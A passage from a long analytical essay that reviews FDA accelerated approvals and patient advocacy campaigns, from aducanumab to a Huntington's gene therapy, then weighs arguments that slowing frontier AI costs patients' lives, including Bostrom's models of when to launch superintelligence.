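In a second analysis they looked at how the FDA had justified 48 conversions to full approval. In 19 cases patients had lived longer. In 21 the evidence was progression-free survival, meaning the time before the cancer grew or the patient died, and in seven it was tumor shrinkage. The FDA converted the last approval despite a negative trial. So in more than half the cases, the company had backed up one surrogate endpoint with another.

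If the seven unresolved approvals are left out, about half of these drugs showed a benefit, so it doesn't follow that most were useless. Many cancer trials also let patients in the control group switch to the new drug once their tumors grow. This is humane, but it can hide a real difference in survival. But AACR notes that some of the statistically clear benefits may have been too small for patients to notice.

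It is harder to say how much time the rule saved. FDA staff who reviewed cancer approvals through 2010 found a median of 3.9 years between accelerated and full approval. Liu and his colleagues found that this interval grew from 1.6 to 3.6 years in the 2013–2017 group. Patients who took a drug that worked presumably gained about that much time. But a company that cannot sell its drug until the trial ends has a strong reason to finish it quickly, so without the rule the wait might have been shorter than these figures suggest.

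The best case for the rule is probably imatinib, a leukemia pill that the FDA approved in 2001 because it cleared cancerous cells from patients' blood and bone marrow. In its main trial, more than 80 percent of newly diagnosed patients were alive ten years later. Full approval came about two and a half years after accelerated approval, which was longer than many people with that leukemia could have waited.

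When a drug fails, the same interval measures how long patients took it without benefit. Liu and his colleagues found that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. That is an improvement, but it still leaves patients with years of side effects and expense when they might have tried something else.

### Aducanumab

The most disputed accelerated approval was for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. It clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with the disease. Many researchers think amyloid helps cause the damage, although several earlier drugs that targeted it had failed to help patients.

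Biogen ran two trials of about 1,640 patients each and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that neither would succeed. After adding later data, the company announced that a high dose had slowed decline in one trial by 22 percent, or 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the high dose did no better than those on placebo. About 40 percent of patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, mostly without serious symptoms.

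In November 2020 none of the 11 members of the FDA's advisory committee would accept the successful trial as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. In June 2021 the agency gave the drug accelerated approval on a different basis, that it removed plaque, and allowed Biogen about nine years to confirm a benefit. Three committee members resigned, including Kesselheim, who later worked on the JAMA study.

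Researchers normally use a surrogate endpoint because they don't yet know how patients will fare. But two large trials of aducanumab had already measured patients' memory and daily functioning. The drug removed a good deal of plaque in both trials, yet patients declined more slowly in only one. If plaque removal reliably predicted a benefit, the other trial should have shown one too. The FDA used the surrogate to get around disappointing clinical results, which was not the purpose of the 1992 rule.

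A similar drug, lecanemab, gave the FDA's defenders some support. In a trial of about 1,800 people, it slowed decline by 27 percent, or 0.45 points on the same scale, and the FDA gave it full approval in July 2023. So removing enough plaque may well help a little. But lecanemab's trial measured how patients were doing, and aducanumab lacked that kind of evidence.

Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, which it knew was "unjustifiably high", according to a congressional investigation. The original label covered everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. The investigators also criticized the FDA for working too closely with the company. Medicare refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and few patients took it. In January 2024 Biogen dropped the drug and canceled the confirmatory trial, leaving it unknown whether the drug worked.

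### The powers Congress added in 2022

In 1992 Mark Harrington doubted that the FDA would ever remove a drug whose company failed to prove that it worked. The agency did remove some, but slowly. In 2011 it gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature births. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the manufacturer asked for a hearing, and Makena stayed on sale until April 2023.

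Congress changed the law in December 2022, partly in response to aducanumab. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, which is close to what TAG had asked for in the saquinavir dispute. The agency must set conditions for the trial, such as enrollment targets and a completion date, by the date of approval. The company must report progress every six months, and it breaks the law if it doesn't pursue the trial diligently. The law also replaced the formal hearing on withdrawing approval with a shorter procedure, in which the company can still see the FDA's reasons, meet with the commissioner or a deputy, and appeal in writing.

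An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency could now withdraw drugs more quickly (HealthDay, 2024). The agency first used the new procedure in February 2024 to withdraw Pepaxto, a blood-cancer drug, after its confirmatory trial raised fears that the drug shortened lives.

The power to require that confirmatory trials start early probably matters more. Shahzad, Naci and Wagner reported in JAMA in 2023 that companies reached full approval or withdrawal sooner when they had begun the confirmatory trial before the accelerated approval. Starting early also makes recruitment easier. But Congress let the FDA decide when to use this power, so the reform's effect depends on whether the agency's leaders want to be strict.

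### Access without approval

Other campaigners wanted access to drugs the FDA had not yet approved. Abigail Burroughs, a student at the University of Virginia, died of head and neck cancer in 2001, at 21. Her oncologist had wanted to give her cetuximab, which was then in trials, but she could not get into a trial or obtain the drug from the company. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, which sued the FDA in 2003.

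The Alliance argued that terminally ill patients had a constitutional right to buy any drug that had passed phase 1. This was nearly the same as ACT UP's first demand of 1988. In 2006 a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court agreed, two to one. The full court reversed the ruling in 2007, eight to two, finding no such right in American history or law. As with laetrile, the court left any exception for the dying to Congress. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

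Burroughs's doctor had guessed well, since a trial later showed that cetuximab helped people with her type of cancer live longer. But only about one in twenty cancer drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market, so a right to all of them would have given patients access mostly to drugs that fail.

Congress did create an exception in 2018. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank in Arizona, had already persuaded about 40 states to pass "right to try" laws, and President Trump signed a federal version that May. It covers people with a life-threatening disease who have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. If a drug has completed phase 1 and is still in development, the company can supply it without asking the FDA or an ethics committee. Trump said at the signing that the law could save hundreds of thousands of lives.

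Hardly anyone has used the law. Companies told the FDA they had supplied only about a dozen drugs under it in its first four and a half years. One reason is that the law removed an obstacle that barely existed. The FDA was already granting more than 99 percent of requests for expanded access, sometimes within hours. Companies were the usual obstacle, as they had been under the treatment IND program of 1987, and the law doesn't require them to supply anything. They worry that a death outside a trial will alarm investors.

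The law's formal title names four patients. One of them, Matthew Bellina, a former Navy pilot with ALS, received an experimental stem-cell treatment that failed its main trial in 2020.

### Eteplirsen

Parents of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy had more success by campaigning for approval of a particular drug. Boys with Duchenne cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Most need a wheelchair by their early teens, and many die in their twenties or thirties. The company Sarepta designed eteplirsen to help about 13 percent of boys with Duchenne make a shortened version of the protein.

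Sarepta's main trial had 12 boys. After about three and a half years of treatment, those tested had around 1 percent of the normal amount of dystrophin. In a later group of 12, the average rose from 0.16 to 0.44 percent of normal. The company also compared the boys in the main trial with untreated boys from patient records, and the treated boys seemed to keep walking longer. But a boy's score on a walking test depends partly on how hard he tries, and families in the trial had strong reason to encourage him.

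At an advisory committee meeting in April 2016, more than 50 members of the public spoke, nearly all in favor of eteplirsen, and some boys addressed the panel from their wheelchairs. The committee narrowly voted against the drug. In September the head of the FDA's drug center, Janet Woodcock, overruled her reviewers and granted accelerated approval. Ellis Unger, a senior official who appealed against her decision, called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo".

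Even a trace of dystrophin may help, and a family with a seven-year-old could not wait for a better trial. But nobody had shown that an increase of less than 1 percent helps, and the drug cost about $300,000 a year or more, depending on the boy's weight. Sarepta missed the FDA's 2021 deadline for the drug's confirmatory trial. Meanwhile, the agency approved two similar Sarepta drugs, again because they raised dystrophin a little. In November 2025, the company announced that the confirmatory trial of those two drugs had missed its main goal.

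### AMX0035

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) paralyzes people and usually kills them within two to five years. AMX0035 combined two older compounds, which the company Amylyx hoped would keep nerve cells alive. In a trial of 137 patients, those taking it declined more slowly than the others, with a difference of about two points on a 48-point scale after 24 weeks. A follow-up suggested they also lived several months longer.

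The ALS Association and other groups asked the FDA to approve AMX0035 without waiting for the results of a larger trial that had already begun. In March 2022 the advisory committee voted six to four that the evidence did not show the drug worked. The FDA took the unusual step of reconvening the committee in September, and it voted seven to two in favor of approval. At that meeting an FDA official asked whether Amylyx would withdraw the drug if the larger trial failed, and one of the company's chief executives promised that it would. The FDA granted full approval that month, so Amylyx had no legal duty to confirm the benefit.

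In March 2024 Amylyx reported that the larger trial, with 664 patients, had found no benefit. The company kept its promise and took the drug off the market within a month.

AMX0035's approval went better than aducanumab's in one respect, because patients learned after 18 months whether the drug worked. The early release didn't ruin the larger trial, which was well advanced by then. The drug was fairly safe, so the main harms were false hope and a list price of about $158,000 a year. If it had worked, people who would have died in those 18 months would have gained some time. With the trial so near completion, it was reasonable for patients to push for early approval, even though the drug turned out not to work.

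### A gene therapy for Huntington's disease

By late 2025 the argument had moved to Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that destroys brain cells and gradually takes away movement, memory and judgment. Each child of a carrier has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it, and no approved treatment slows it. The Dutch company uniQure had developed a gene therapy, AMT-130, that requires only one operation. Surgeons drill small holes in the skull and inject a harmless virus deep into the brain. The virus carries instructions that reduce production of huntingtin, the protein whose abnormal form causes the damage.

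uniQure's first trials involved about 40 people, according to HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years*, an article on a news site that scientists write for families with the disease. Some had a sham operation, in which surgeons delivered no drug. After a year many of these people could have the real treatment, so the trial had no control group of its own for longer comparisons. uniQure instead compared the treated patients with similar people in Enroll-HD, a study that simply follows people with the disease.

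In September 2025 uniQure announced that the high dose had slowed the disease by 75 percent over three years. That figure came from comparing 12 treated patients with 940 matched controls (NeurologyLive, 2025). The company planned to apply for accelerated approval early in 2026. It said the FDA had told it in November 2024 that such a comparison could be the main evidence (Huntington's Disease News, *uniQure’s plan for AMT-130 approval hits snag at FDA*). A year later, the company reported that the agency had changed its mind.

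In March 2026 the FDA recommended a new trial in which some patients would again have a sham operation. A senior official, speaking anonymously, then attacked uniQure in a call with reporters and described an earlier study as "stone-cold negative", according to Bloomberg Law's *UniQure Huntington Drug a Failed Product, FDA Official Says* (2026). The official presumably meant the comparison with sham surgery, which had shown no significant difference after 12 months. Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA rejects uniQure Huntington's gene therapy AMT-130, demands randomised trial* reports that the official also accused the company of a "distorted or manipulated comparison".

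The tone was unusual, but the scientific objection was serious. People who have had brain surgery hope to improve and may do better on tests for that reason, while people in an observational study have no such hope. Matching can account for differences that researchers have measured, such as age and severity, but not for this one. The sham comparison, though, was too small and short to prove that the therapy doesn't work. HDBuzz's *The road ahead for uniQure* (2026) points out that uniQure had designed that part of the trial to test safety.

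Patients and many scientists thought a sham operation was too much to ask, because volunteers would have an invasive procedure for nothing and then spend years unable to try other experimental drugs. The FDA official replied that surgeons wouldn't need to drill into anyone's skull. They could put patients under anesthesia and make "one to three nicks" in the scalp, according to BioSpace's *FDA Official Fires Back at UniQure, Doubles Down on Sham-Controlled Trial*. That answers the most serious part of the objection, but volunteers would still have to go years without trying other experimental drugs.

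### The patients' campaign and the FDA's reversal

On January 22, 2026, four Huntington's organizations delivered two printed petitions to the FDA with more than 48,000 signatures. Supporters also lobbied Congress. *‘Ready to fight the fight’* (2026), a blog post by a man who carries the gene, describes the campaign. Lauren Holder, an advocate who also carries it, said the community had never done anything like this, and that every delay narrowed her "window" for treatment.

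One of the petitions, *Bring Hope to Huntington's Disease Families*, asked the FDA to honor its previous guidance and accept the comparison with outside patients. This was a narrower demand than the Abigail Alliance's, because the petitioners were asking for accelerated approval on terms they understood the FDA to have already accepted.

In June the FDA reversed itself again and agreed that the three-year results could support an application. It was also open to a confirmatory trial without sham surgery, according to NeurologyLive's *FDA Allows AMT-130 Huntington Disease Data to Support Planned BLA Submission* (2026). The Huntington's Disease Society of America credited a community that had "united like never before", as quoted in Being Patient's *Huntington’s Gene Therapy Back on Track to File for FDA Approval*.

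The timing suggests that a change of leadership at the FDA was another cause. The agency received the petitions in January, hardened its position in March, and gave way only after the departures of its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran the center that reviews gene therapies. *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (Bell, 2026) called the decision "another regulatory U-turn" after the two left. The campaign may have helped by making the dispute damaging for the agency, but the new officials seem to have mattered more than any new argument, since the main evidence was the same three-year data that the FDA had found insufficient in March.

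New evidence arrived in September, after uniQure had applied, and it was less impressive. uniQure (2026) reported that after four years the 12 high-dose patients had declined 44 percent more slowly than the controls on its main scale. The p-value was 0.144, meaning a useless treatment would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven. On a second scale, which rates how well people manage work, money and daily tasks, the patients declined 61 percent more slowly, a difference that looked much less like chance.

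uniQure blamed missing data and "survivor bias" in an updated control group, meaning that the controls who were still in the study after four years may have been the healthier ones. When it went back to the earlier control group, the slowing on the main scale rose to 54 percent and the p-value fell to 0.041, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The company's explanation may be right. But if the result passes or fails depending on which controls the company uses, the FDA had good reason to worry about the method. At three years, by contrast, the result held up in an updated analysis of 15 high-dose patients.

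The FDA accepted the application in November and set May 1, 2027, as its target date for a decision. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* describes a planned confirmatory trial of about 200 people. Two thirds will get AMT-130 and the rest standard care, and researchers will compare how well the two groups manage everyday activities over three years. This should settle whether a difference as large as 75 percent is real, but it can't rule out the effect of hope, because everyone will know who had the operation. If the trial failed, withdrawing approval would also do less than it does for a pill, because patients already treated can't undo a gene therapy.

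### An agency without a permanent leader

The FDA officials who have to make this decision may not be the ones who accepted the application. Kyle Diamantas took over as acting commissioner when Makary resigned in May. In November the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent post, Heidi Overton, after Republican senators wavered (Scripps News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). Diamantas then resigned too, effective December 4, and Sara Brenner became acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). Brenner, an adviser to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had pushed for more scrutiny of a COVID-19 vaccine, but that is weak evidence of how she will treat a gene therapy.

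ACT UP and its allies had won written rules that any commissioner had to apply. The accelerated approval rule remains, but its central phrase, "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, leaves so much to judgment that data from the same 12 patients could be judged inadequate in March and adequate in June. Because of this instability, a company can't plan a five-year trial around the rule, and patients can't tell whether a refusal reflects the evidence or the official who made it.

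### Faster trials and simulated patients

The government has also been trying to make the trials themselves faster. In the fall of 2026 the health department announced a program called SURPASS, run by its research agency ARPA-H. The program is meant to build permanent trials that can test one drug after another, share control groups between drugs, and use AI to help run the trials and computer models to predict results.

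Doctors for America, a group of more than 40,000 physicians and trainees, objected in an October statement, *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026). It warned that rare or delayed side effects show up only when doctors observe real patients. If researchers enroll fewer people, or replace some of the control group with simulations, they may miss a danger until the drug is in wide use. The group also complained that the government had not explained how it would check the models. It wanted published standards, independent review and no proprietary algorithms that outsiders can't examine. It saw the program, together with FDA proposals to shorten trials and change the standard of proof, as a "revolutionary change in drug approval".

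These objections are much stronger against simulated patients than against shared control groups. In 2020 a British trial called RECOVERY tested several COVID-19 treatments against the same control group, and within about three months it showed that a cheap steroid saved lives. When treatments share a control group, fewer people go without a new drug, which AIDS activists would have welcomed. A simulated control group is closer to what uniQure did with Enroll-HD, with the added difficulty that some of the patients are not real people. A model can only predict from what researchers already know about a disease, and they don't know very much about Huntington's or ALS.

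### Who pays for patient groups

Critics of the newer campaigns often point to industry money. In 2017, McCoy and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that at least 83 percent of 104 of the largest American patient groups took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Rose and colleagues surveyed a broader sample that year and found that about two thirds of groups had industry funding and about one in eight got more than half of their income from it.

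The connections can take other forms. The ALS Association had put money from its Ice Bucket Challenge into developing AMX0035. While it was urging the FDA to approve the drug, it stood to get back more than it had invested if the drug sold. The head of patient advocacy at uniQure wrote to the Huntington's community two days before the petitions arrived, praising its "extraordinary efforts". In each case a company also stood to gain a great deal from the patients' public argument, though none of this was secret or improper.

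It is hard to show that the money changes what groups ask for. Companies give to groups that already agree with them, and dying patients want drugs whether or not anyone pays them. Some funded groups also oppose what companies want, as the National Organization for Rare Disorders did when it opposed a bill that would have let companies sell drugs on less evidence. Funding probably has more effect on which campaigns grow large, because a group that wants a drug approved can find a sponsor with a professional staff, while a group that wants a longer trial usually can't.

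ACT UP had been less exposed to this. It raised most of its money from members and supporters, and it protested against drug companies as well as the FDA. Its members had no sponsor to offend when they asked for cheaper AZT or better testing of saquinavir.

### What ACT UP's successors learned

In November 2023 an ACT UP veteran with HIV accused the newer groups of misusing ACT UP's history. *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, published in The Nation, argues that these groups remember only the demand for speed. It says the activists' real motto was "Access AND answers", and that they fought as hard for better research as for faster approval. The veteran regrets that the slogan about the FDA killing people was so useful to politicians and companies who already wanted weaker rules.

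The essay's immediate target was the Promising Pathways Act, which the rare-disease organization had opposed. The bill would have created a "conditional approval" that didn't require even the surrogate evidence needed for accelerated approval. Companies would then have had up to eight years to supply data, which could come from patient registries instead of controlled trials. The essay's main objection is the one Harrington had raised in 1992, that a company has little reason to finish a trial once it can sell the drug. AACR reported that Cliff made nearly the same point about cancer drugs, saying that the FDA gives up "significant leverage" over any further trials once it grants full approval.

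This argument has some historical support. When experts reviewed the drugs that had reached the American market before the 1962 law, they judged about a third of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed those drugs for years without noticing, which suggests that doctors and patients can't reliably sort good drugs from bad ones by experience.

The author would rather bring back parallel track on a large scale and make companies finish their trials before selling anything. This is attractive for pills but much harder for a gene therapy that requires brain surgery, and a small company with no product to sell could not treat thousands of people for free.

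The newer groups also have a better case than the essay allows. People with Huntington's have no approved drug that slows their disease, just as people with AIDS had none before 1987. A three-year trial will come too late for many who have symptoms now. The petitioners asked the FDA to apply an existing rule that requires a confirmatory trial, though some of their allies want patients to be able to bypass the agency. In Reason's *Huntington's patients shouldn't need the FDA's permission to take risks* (2026), the physician Jeffrey Singer accepts that scientists have legitimate questions about AMT-130, but argues that informed patients and their doctors should be free to decide before the FDA does.

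uniQure expects to start screening volunteers for its confirmatory trial before the end of 2026, some months ahead of the FDA's decision. If the company enrolls most of its 200 patients by May, an early approval would leave the trial largely intact. If it has enrolled only a few, patients who want the operation will have little reason to accept a one-in-three chance of going without it.

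## The argument that slowing AI costs patients' lives

The families who petitioned the FDA about Huntington's disease in 2026 could name the treatment they wanted. Opponents of an AI slowdown make a similar argument for patients whose treatments nobody has invented yet. They expect AI to find cures, so they think each year of delay will kill people those cures would have saved.

People began making this argument almost as soon as others proposed slowing AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The AI researcher Andrew Ng called this "a terrible idea" and pointed to new uses of AI in health care and education. That October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went much further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*,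 writing that slowing AI would lead to deaths and that preventing the AI that could have saved people was "a form of murder".

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in a 2024 essay that AI could soon compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps reduce cancer deaths by 95 percent. Amodei also worries about the dangers of AI, and in September 2026 he published another essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which EconoTimes' *Cyber attacks?* (2026) links to his fears of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. His opponents accepted the forecast but objected to slowing down. In November, Joel Thayer (2026), in *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, called for AI companies to work on cancer instead of on AI that improves itself. Four days later, Mika Newton (2026) made the case against a slowdown to doctors in the magazine *Medical Economics*, in *Why a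 slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*.

Newton mainly claims that medical AI already saves lives, while Andreessen and Amodei's claim is about cures from future frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Evidence for the first claim does little to support the second.

### Newton's evidence from hospitals

Newton runs a company that assembles patients' medical histories from the places that have treated them. He begins with a Johns Hopkins estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year, which he calls "the baseline a slowdown would protect". Slightly under half of those people die. The figure is an extrapolation from error rates for particular diseases. AI could prevent only some of these deaths and disabilities, and nobody knows how many.

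His first example is sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Johns Hopkins researchers installed software in five hospitals that monitored the vital signs and laboratory results of 590,736 patients. Newton reports that sepsis deaths were 18.7 percent lower among flagged patients when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

He gives the figure correctly, but it doesn't compare hospitals with and without AI. The software had flagged all 6,877 sepsis patients in the original study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. The researchers compared patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed promptly with those whose alerts went unconfirmed for longer. After they adjusted for how sick the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, or about one fewer death per 30 patients. This is good evidence that fast treatment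 matters. The software probably helped some doctors act faster, but patients with prompt confirmation may also have had more attentive doctors or more obvious symptoms.

Other sepsis software has done badly. Researchers at the University of Michigan reported in 2021 that a widely used program from the records company Epic missed two thirds of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. Newton has seen hospitals scale back AI tools that produced "noise instead of insight", and concedes that they were right to do it.

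His second example is stronger. Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women in a breast-screening program to standard care, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to a system in which AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. In the AI group, one radiologist read each scan, or two if it was among the riskiest. Newton cites early results showing that radiologists detected 29 percent more cancers in the AI group, with no increase in false alarms and 44 percent less reading work.

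Gommers and colleagues published the full results, with two years of follow-up, in *The Lancet* in January 2026, ten months before Newton wrote. The new information was about interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These tend to be more dangerous, and a screening program exists largely to prevent them.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
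| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group, which was almost the same size as the other group, had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists would have found some of them at the next screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

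The trial did not measure deaths, which would take many more years. A cancer found at screening is a surrogate endpoint, much as a higher CD4 count was for AZT. The trial does show that radiologists could do the same job with a little over half the reading, and probably do it somewhat better. That would help a specialty short of staff, though nobody yet knows how many lives it would save.

But a frontier slowdown would not obviously affect either tool. Both are specialized programs, as are most of the more than 1,500 AI-enabled medical devices that Newton says the FDA has authorized. He acknowledges that none of them resembles the systems in the headlines, and asks advocates of a slowdown to exempt medicine if they mean only frontier models. Amodei had already specified the frontier in his title. Newton's warning about a hospital giving up its stroke detector would apply to a badly drafted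 law, which is a good reason to draft the law carefully.

Newton also argues that the case for a slowdown rests on a "thought experiment", which should not outrank a randomized trial. But no randomized trial can test whether AI will cause human extinction. The Swedish trial tested an AI system that reads mammograms, so it doesn't show that frontier models will produce cures, which are as much a forecast as the catastrophes.

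### An FDA for AI

Some people who want stricter rules for AI have taken the FDA as their model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that AI systems should go through a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. Opponents of an "FDA for AI" cite the drug lag and the AIDS protests as proof that an agency afraid of approving something harmful will keep useful things from dying people. Supporters of faster AI now also use the FDA critics' phrase "invisible graveyard", according to Tristan Harris, who hosted an interview about AI and cancer for the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the AI industry.

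The AIDS record supports these opponents of an AI slowdown less than they suppose. The FDA approved AZT quickly, and most of the drugs that Larry Kramer accused it of withholding did not work. ACT UP wanted a faster FDA with patients on its committees, and some ACT UP members later asked the agency to require stricter evidence. Their history supports building exceptions into a regulator's rules from the start more strongly than it supports having no regulator.

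Drug-style approval may also fit frontier AI poorly, as Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in 2024. A drug is a fixed substance that a company tests for a particular use. But developers keep changing an AI model, other companies build products on it, and the worst harms may be ones nobody has thought to test for.

### Bostrom's risky operation

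Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has spent much of his career warning that AI could cause human extinction, makes the most careful version of the argument about future cures. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers when people should launch an AI far more capable than humans, counting only the interests of people alive now.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having surgery for severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics often use. The operation might kill the patient immediately. Without it, the risk on any single day is small, but the disease will almost certainly be fatal before long. The disease represents aging and illness, which kill about 170,000 people a day.

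In his simplest model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, medicine reverses aging and everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

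If *x* is the chance of failure, launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

This result comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if life also became twice as good. Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97 percent risk. Outside the model, people can also wait and make the technology safer.

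His next model includes waiting. Safety research reduces the risk by some fraction every year, while people continue to die of ordinary causes. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes about two percentage points of risk. During that year, 2.5 percent of people in the model die. A fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting deprives about 2 percent of people of the chance of a much longer life. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, and the best wait in the model is only eight months.

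This result depends on an unrealistic death rate. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people. The model uses more than three times that rate because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. If the formula uses the actual rate, which rises to about 0.9 percent as today's population ages, the best wait is roughly nine years instead of eight months. At an initial risk of 5 percent, launching at once is still the best choice under the formula.

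### What the richer models change

Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about years in the distant future, so he discounts future years at 3 percent a year. Life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer. And a person's thousandth year may be worth less to them than their fiftieth, which makes them less willing to gamble. The table gives the best waiting times if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above.

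| Model | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic waiting model | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth gradually less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The waits are longest when the risk is high and researchers are reducing it at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow, so in that case going ahead is usually best in the basic model. Discounting can reverse that result. If the risk is 50 percent and safety work achieves nothing, launching at once is best in the basic model, but never launching is best in the version that adds only discounting.

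Even in the cautious versions, the decision-maker accepts a lot of danger. In the last row, a decision-maker who starts at a 50 percent risk waits more than eight years and then launches with about a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time before anyone can build such a system from the time between building it and releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study it and use it in their work. In one scenario, the system is ten years away, and safety work reduces the risk by 5 percent a year until it arrives. The annual rate then jumps to 70 percent for about four months, drops to 25 percent for another year, and then falls further. The best pause is about four months if the initial risk is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent or higher.

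If decision-makers in this scenario could also speed up the first ten years, they would launch almost nine years early at a risk of 20 or 50 percent. Bostrom sums up this pattern as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should get to the dangerous technology quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it. This advice depends on the assumed burst of safety progress. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect one, but the rates he uses are guesses.

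In another version, researchers test the system as they go and launch it only when the results are good enough. This is closer to how the FDA treats a drug than a fixed delay is. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Bostrom also says it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that medical advances made without it would soon slow age-related decline by 90 percent. This is in tension with Newton's argument, because the more lives ordinary medical AI can save, the less patients lose by waiting for superintelligence.

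Bostrom points out that old and sick people should generally want an earlier AI launch than young and healthy people, since they are less likely to survive a delay. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as coming too early, pushing the work into military programs or less cautious countries, or becoming permanent. He is most comfortable with a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

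### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom says that he considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician strongly influenced by Bostrom's earlier work, called that statement a "deniability clause" in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first.

Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes. If an ordinary person were asked what risk of extinction in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, he expects they would call the question crazy rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. He is probably right about the reaction, though people's first answers to strange questions aren't always a good guide to what they want.

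Readers made similar objections in comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote that existing people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and that counting years of life leaves this out. He thought the surgery comparison left the decision to a planner, without regard for the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the odds. He agreed that concern for children is a reason to wait, but said people also have aging parents to worry about, which is a reason to hurry.

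Another critic objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything on a small chance of immortality, in which case humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies, as philosophers commonly do, and that he would not endorse that view as the whole truth. He added that governments care much more about their current citizens than about people in future millennia. The critic accepted this but thought almost any politician would still be horrified by the end of humanity, even if everyone alive had a pleasant life first.

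A third objection is that the simple model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a certainty that 97 percent of people die so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous, even though, unlike the first, it is sure to leave survivors to continue humanity. Bostrom replied that the model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop. That is a fair defense of the model, but in making it he concedes that a higher life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch.

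The critics are right that the paper is easy to misuse. Bostrom says in both the introduction and the conclusion that he is considering only existing people, but his line about surgery being the appropriate analogy doesn't include that condition. Quoting that line alone makes his case sound much stronger than it is.

### An illustration: one year's delay

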